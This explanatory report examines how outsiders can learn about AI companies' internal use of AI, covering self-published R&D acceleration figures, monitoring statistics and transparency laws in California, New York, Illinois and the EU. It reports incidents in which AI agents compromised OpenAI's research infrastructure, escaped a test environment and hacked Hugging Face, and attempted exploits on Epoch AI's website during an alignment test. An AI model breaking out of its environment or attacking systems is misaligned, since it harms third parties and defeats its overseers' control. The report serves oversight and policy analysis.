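# Making companies' internal use of AI visible to regulators and the public

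## What is internal AI deployment, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the organisation that runs it, whether or not outsiders can use the same system. A bank that scores loan applications with a purchased model deploys AI internally, and so does an AI company whose engineers use a model to write code that customers never see. In both cases, most of the people affected are outside the organisation and may have no way of knowing that the system exists.

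Researchers who study AI companies often define internal deployment more narrowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same wording. This definition excludes the bank, which did not develop its model, and also excludes models that a company both sells and uses. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that its staff relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and for generating data. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6 and find out what it could do, but they could not find out that way how much of Anthropic's own work it was doing.

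### AI that builds AI, and AI that helps decide about people

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by revenue, spending or training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. These developers' most closely watched internal use of AI is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI, such as writing code, running experiments and monitoring training runs. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes AI agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

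Anthropic is a well-documented case. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A METR team then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

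The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can do little to reduce this uncertainty, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

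The other main form of internal deployment is the use of AI, often bought from a vendor, by employers, lenders, insurers, landlords and hospitals in consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or similar goods. A lawsuit that the American job seeker Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, illustrates how this looks to an applicant. Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that all of them had turned him down. Workday denied that its software discriminated and said that its customers made the hiring decisions. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied, which suggests that no person had read the application, but he could not see which features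 each employer had switched on or how other applicants had fared.

Mobley knew from his rejection letters that somebody had decided about him, but when a company automates its AI research, nobody outside receives a similar notice, so no particular outsider has a reason to start asking about it.

### What a released product gives away

Once a company releases an AI system, outsiders produce evidence about it without needing the company's permission. Customers complain or post what they find, researchers run tests, journalists write about failures, and competitors compare the product with their own. Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders learn about internal use only when the company chooses to disclose it. They compare internal and external deployment by how the developer configures the system, who has access to it and what it does.

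| | Released to outsiders | Used inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards; sometimes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request; permission to run code and launch training runs |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface with limited permissions | Staff can rewrite the system's instructions and connect it to other tools; AI systems can call on one another |
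| Applications | Services to customers at arm's length, with little access to sensitive data | Analysis of detailed user data, company strategy, work on the next model |

Because the internal and public versions are configured differently, testing the public one may reveal little about the internal one, even when both come from the same underlying model. The difference in access creates other risks, since an employee with the right permissions could cause harm with an internal system, either deliberately or through a badly written instruction. As an example of an internal application, Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that the Grok model would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Users see the resulting feed but not the system that arranged it.

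Unlike public products, internal systems also need not come in versions with release dates. Engineers can keep training a model on the company's own code, give it new tools, or split it into variants. Staff may gradually come to depend on what began as an experiment, so there may be no clear deployment date. A company might struggle to list its own internal systems, let alone describe them to an official.

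Kwon and Casper write about frontier developers, and their comparison only partly applies to an employer that uses a hiring tool. The tool's vendor has customers who can test it and complain, but those customers are employers, not applicants, and the employer chooses the settings. A single applicant also cannot detect unfairness. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women. Each of the 85 rejected women sees only her own rejection, and the pattern appears only in records that the employer or the vendor holds. A bias audit, which tests whether a tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates, requires access to those records.

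Outsiders do see some signs of internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude, and that unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Outsiders therefore learn something when a developer has a result to show off or when something goes badly wrong, but they learn little about everyday use from either.

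### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

For Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the gap between first internal use and public documentation was six weeks. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a public account of its abilities, tests and risks, an early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. The card came out on April 7. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which the company had not done before. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own infrastructure.

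Frontier AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper gives the example of one model that was used internally for at least six weeks before it was publicly announced.

The public heard of the model sooner, by accident. On March 26, thirty days into its internal use, Fortune (2026) reported that descriptions of Mythos, including a draft blog post, were in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with some early customers and called it the most capable it had built.

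Some delay before release is desirable because it leaves time for tests. Anthropic did give Mythos to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. But the company chose those testers, and it had opened the model to its staff for "widespread internal use", which goes well beyond testing. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The risk analysis that Anthropic had published in February named Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most, but by the end of that month staff had access to Mythos, which was much stronger.

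In April, only a small group of partners got access, for defensive cybersecurity work. General access to a model of this class came in June, according to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*. Amodei presented the wait of about four months as a sacrifice the company made for safety.

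Other models are never released, so outsiders can't learn about them from a launch. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and did not intend to release. The company said it routinely trained exploratory models of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

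In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A release takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building filters and interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and the press. Patel also points out that as progress speeds up, a delay of the same number of weeks means a larger difference in ability. His forecast is based on incentives, and it seems plausible for a company far in the lead but less so for one that needs revenue from its newest model to keep going.

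### Who wants to know, and how they might find out

People affected by a consequential decision need to know three things in time to act: that AI was involved, what information about them it used, and whom to ask for a correction or review.

A regulator has to know which firms and systems fall under its rules before it can demand anything from them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which the regulator often cannot obtain the facts that would establish its authority until that authority is clear. It then needs enough detail to check what a firm reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relevant facts for frontier developers into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

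Investors want to know how much a firm's earnings and legal exposure depend on AI that they cannot inspect. If the firm is a frontier developer, they also want to know whether its best models will ever become products. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Workers need to know, preferably before any change takes effect, whether software monitors, ranks or schedules them and whether their employer plans to use it to do their tasks.

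The general public has no single decision to contest, but it has an interest in how developers use their models internally overall, because that use helps determine which products will exist and how soon. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Serving one of these groups does not serve the rest. A quarterly summary in a regulator's files is no use to a rejected applicant, and a letter to each applicant gives the public no overview unless somebody collects the letters. Information can reach outsiders through six main channels:

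- Voluntary publication: a firm chooses to tell the public about its own use of AI, as Anthropic did in the Mythos system card.
- Confidential filing: a firm must report to a regulator but need not publish the report. California and New York require large frontier developers to file summaries of this kind about internal use every quarter.
- Individual notice: a firm tells the affected person that it has used, or will use, AI in a decision about them.
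- Public register: anyone can search a list of AI systems in use, with standard facts about each.
- Inspection: outsiders examine a firm's systems or records, or question its staff, as METR did at Anthropic.
- Insiders: current or former employees tell a regulator, a journalist or the public what they have seen.

Laws that require a filing, a notice or an entry in a register apply only under certain conditions. The condition may be a compute threshold, or how heavily a manager relies on a tool's score. Outsiders usually cannot observe whether a firm has met it, so when they find no disclosure, they cannot tell whether the firm broke the law or the law never covered it. This is called null compliance. For example, if a job applicant finds no notice on an employer's website, the company may not use AI in hiring, its managers may rely on AI too little for the rule to apply, or it may be ignoring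 the rule.

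## What do AI companies volunteer about their own use of AI?

OpenAI has argued that AI companies should have to report publicly on how far they have automated their own research. In the second half of 2026 it published two such reports without waiting for a rule. The second, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on November 18 and covers AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main result. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex tasks involving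 inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

| OpenAI's figure for October 2026 | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks; 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks | Tasks that researchers gave to agents and agents finished alone | Work that researchers kept for themselves |
| 79% for checking training runs; 25% for inference code | Success within one type of work | How much each type of work matters to progress |
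| $2,400 of use per day by the median researcher | Agents' use at the prices OpenAI charges customers | OpenAI's own costs, and the value of the output |
| 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day | Running time, in units of eight hours | How much of that time produced anything useful |

The Rundown AI points out that the mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. In a hypothetical case where agents finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, they succeed 23% of the time if 26% of the delegated tasks are easy. If researchers learn to delegate more easy tasks, raising that share to 72%, the success rate reaches 46% even though the agents have not improved.

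The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hide some of the agents' improvement.

OpenAI also had to decide whether each agent succeeded. For the success rates in its September report, it used an AI classifier and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a rate of 50%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figure of 46% is stricter in this respect, because it counts only tasks that agents finished without help.

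The spending figure covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, because OpenAI counts them all as researchers. The median member of this group used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, so the figure roughly quadrupled in two months. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by OpenAI staff and outside academics (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), found fast growth outside research too. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output of tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, grew more than 50-fold, and that of the median employee in a legal role grew 13-fold. Such numbers are good evidence that staff have taken up the tools, but they don't reliably show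 how much more work staff get done.

OpenAI also included some unflattering material. According to The Rundown AI, the staff it interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much of the research Claude leads

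Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The best-known result is that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

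*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator assigned each a level of automation from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the work from a broad instruction and people only supervise. The final index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI.

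No category reached AL5, but more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. If much of the work was already just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest change in Claude's abilities, or in how the evaluator judged them, could explain the jump from 1% to 26%. This is harder to rule out because Claude helped rate its own contribution.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% also have different denominators, so they do not show that OpenAI had automated more. OpenAI's figure is a share of the work that researchers delegated, while Anthropic's is a share of all the research and development work it measured. A company that delegated very little could still score high on OpenAI's measure.

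Anthropic's figures on oversight have no counterpart in OpenAI's reports. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses much of what they attempt. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often the monitor catches dangerous actions that testers plant.

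Anthropic reported how it split computing power between capability and safety research in a single week of July. It cautioned that the split is a poor guide to its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does.

### The share of code written by AI

Companies made claims about AI-written code before they published anything as elaborate as these indices. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that within six months AI would be writing 90% of all code. Judging such a prediction requires deciding what counts as code. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, counted only what programmers commit to the relevant repositories, the shared stores where a company keeps its code, which excludes throwaway scripts that nobody saves.

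Even on that definition, the post's author guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. For example, an engineer who writes 100 useful lines a day might start keeping another 900 AI-written lines a day that hardly matter. AI would then write 90% of the engineer's code, but useful output would barely change.

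By mid-2026 Anthropic was reporting how much code its engineers merged as well as the share Claude wrote. Tom's Hardware covered its statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's main codebase), and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic's August risk report gave the share only as a "large majority", so a reader comparing the two could not tell whether or how it had changed.

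The volume of code is more informative to outsiders than the share written by AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated what the eightfold rise would imply if each line were as useful and concise as before 2025. Under several standard economic models, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The main question is the quality of the added code, which outsiders cannot judge without access to Anthropic's repositories.

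The same mid-2026 publication included results from internal tests. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In another test, each new model has to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. These tests avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but Anthropic designed, ran and reported them itself.

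### Estimates of overall speed

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports address the broader question of how much AI speeds up the company's research as a whole. Some of the evidence comes from asking staff. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan discusses a system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median twofold gain in their own work. For Mythos Preview, the claimed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The post considers so large a gain very unlikely. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that informal reports from staff had reached about 12 times by November.

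That seems inconsistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how both could be true. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. Doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires them to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and calls the result very uncertain.

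Self-reports are still weak evidence, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

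Anthropic has nonetheless let METR examine such documents since at least October 2025, when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered internal and external use of two earlier Claude models. Reviewers who see both the public and private versions of a report can compare them, and in August 2026 the two differed on an important point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

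The difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that it already had.

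### When agents break into systems

Companies have less reason to volunteer bad news, such as OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI has linked this pause to its models' hack of Hugging Face.

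OpenAI published its findings on the hack, and METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Hugging Face could also examine its own systems. But the breach of OpenAI's infrastructure had no outside victim to raise the alarm or dispute the company's account, so the public depended on OpenAI to report it.

The September report, seven weeks after the shutdown, showed how the restrictions had affected OpenAI's research. In August, the company confined work on Astra to more secure environments because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training and experiments analysed fell by a further 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. This information would be useful to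 anyone designing a rule to slow work on a dangerous model, but an official probably would not have thought to ask for it.

An organisation that AI agents target can also report the incident. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 13 report on three events in October, two to six weeks earlier, in which AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during an outside evaluator's alignment test. A target can describe what reached its own servers, but it needs the evaluator or the developer to explain what the agents had been told to do and why they did something else.

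### Who chooses the measure and the moment

The main argument for voluntary reporting is that it provides evidence outsiders could not have produced. For example, METR used an index that combines many benchmark results to measure whether progress at Anthropic has sped up, and the answer depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace has not changed. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

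OpenAI's reports are similarly useful because OpenAI explains its definitions in enough detail for readers to find the weaknesses, and outsiders such as Emberson can build on the numbers. A regulator that had to agree on a standard measure first would probably have received figures much later.

OpenAI and Anthropic also decide when to publish, and both have had other reasons to talk about acceleration. OpenAI released its September figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's figures on merged code came out days after the company filed to go public, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was preparing for the same share offering when it invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,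 Associated Press).

These motives could lead companies to select evidence that makes their progress look faster or slower than it is, even when every published number is correct. Fast progress appeals to investors and supports a call for regulation, but it also suggests that a company may be crossing its own safety thresholds. Sceptics at Redwood Research thought Anthropic's productivity claims for Mythos were too high, while METR thought the public wording of the August report made the acceleration sound smaller than the private figures implied.

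A series that a company calculates the same way every few months is harder to distort than a single striking figure, because readers could notice a change of method or a missing edition. OpenAI has said it will keep publishing while it refines its methods, and Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor measures such as its automation index. Either company could drop these plans. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for letting METR in and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but he also wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

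## What must frontier developers report by law about internal use?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to tell a state agency about catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but that depends on untested readings of the Act.

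### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would need just under four months to do that much work. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must report on internal use.

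Frontier developers must report on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model used only inside the company can pose this risk, because the definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment". But a company that uses AI to double the speed of its research doesn't have to report that unless it sees a way the speedup could lead to a catastrophe.

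Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage these risks, and they must follow it. Three of its ten required topics deal with models that the public may never see. The framework has to describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering;
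- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a separate transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments for a model, only when it makes that model available to outsiders. The law therefore did not require Anthropic to publish anything about Model 2, its unreleased internal model.

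Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. The developer can switch to another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. Cal OES accepts the summaries through an online portal, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

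The word "any" weakens this duty, because the obligation to carry out assessments comes from the company's own framework, not from the clause. A company that promises few assessments in its framework will have little to summarise.

The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries through a records request, and lawmakers may never learn their contents either. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not require that report to cover the summaries. Cal OES may also pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature or the federal government, but the law does not include the summaries among the documents it may share this way.

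Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and say whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

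In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently without injuring anyone. The hack is one of the best-known losses of control so far, but it may not have been a reportable incident. Read literally, the definition covers it only if the damage reached the scale of a catastrophe or the agents deceived OpenAI in the specified way.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

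### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also repeats most of California's wording on internal use, but it gives the regulator more power. A developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies and write rules requiring further reporting or publication.

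New York will also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a statement that gives their business names, offices, main owners and contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The list will reduce null compliance because anyone will be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them. It won't show why a company is missing or name any models.

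Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first to require yearly independent audits. From 2028, auditors will check whether large developers comply with the law's requirements for frameworks, including those on managing the risks of internal use. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

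| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
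| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a public list | Every year, with a public list |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First yearly state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. That makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. But New York and California define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York's shorter deadline does not require companies to report any more kinds of events.

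### When an internal model is on the EU market

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a coding agent, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The Act applies to a system when a company puts it "into service". Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use", so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers systems used internally within the EU. They draw on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A system that only staff in San Francisco use would not obviously count as put "into service" under this definition.

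A developer might respond that its internal systems are research, which the Act exempts in two places. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think this exemption ends once staff start using the system for real work. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops specifically for scientific research and development and puts into service solely for that purpose. Kwon and Casper think this protects models built to study how AI misbehaves, for example, but not the use of AI to develop commercial products faster. Their argument is strong for a general coding agent, which nobody developed specifically for science, but weaker for a system that only designs and runs experiments.

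The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal use, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions these models only in connection with "placing on the market". But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models usually need tools and connections to other software before they can do internal work, so Kwon and Casper expect the recital to cover most models that companies use internally.

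But Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A model that writes most of the code behind a company's products is arguably essential to providing them, but a model that helps design next year's model is a less clear case. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so a court could decide the matter on other grounds.

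The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even for a model they never release. They have to give regulators a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities, only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for models used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

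This does not fit well with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should also be due. If it does not, it is unclear why the Code would apply to a purely internal model.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that the American and European rules share three weaknesses: it is unclear which internal uses they cover, they set fixed points for assessing systems that change continuously, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist.

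They point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", which could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its output. Their criticism is broader than the statutes support, because they treat extensive use as the threshold at which the duties begin. The word appears in the passage about when a company reviews its safeguards, but the duty to file summaries applies to "internal use" without qualification, so a company could not avoid filing by arguing that its staff use a model only lightly.

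Since the company writes the framework, it can still decide how widely a model must spread before a review is necessary. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before opening the model to most staff, but another company might wait until hundreds of engineers depended on its model. The statutes also don't define when testing a model becomes using it. OpenAI's agents were in a research environment before they attacked Hugging Face, and a company could argue that summaries of internal use need not cover such experiments.

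With fixed filing dates, the state would often learn about a model's internal use from the public announcement, or at about the same time. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company published its system card. If a company files every 91 days, and the start of internal use is unrelated to the filing dates, a 42-day period will include a filing date only 46% of the time.

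Models also change between filings. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February, while giving it new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but no single change was large enough to require an update under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code is meant to avoid this by tying new assessments to events, such as a model gaining access to more tools or computing power, but the provider still judges whether the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. An advantage of fixed dates is that an official can see that a filing is late without knowing anything about the model.

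New York learns from registration which companies to question, but not what to ask them about. All three states require summaries of assessments, but not the underlying test results or logs. Neither California nor New York has set up an independent way to check a summary against what happened inside the company, although California protects some employees who report violations. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to include the underlying data and methods in their confidential filings. That would help only if the agency employed people who could interpret them.

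### Powerful models below the compute threshold

All three state laws use 10^26 operations as their trigger, which already misses some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the models' training compute.

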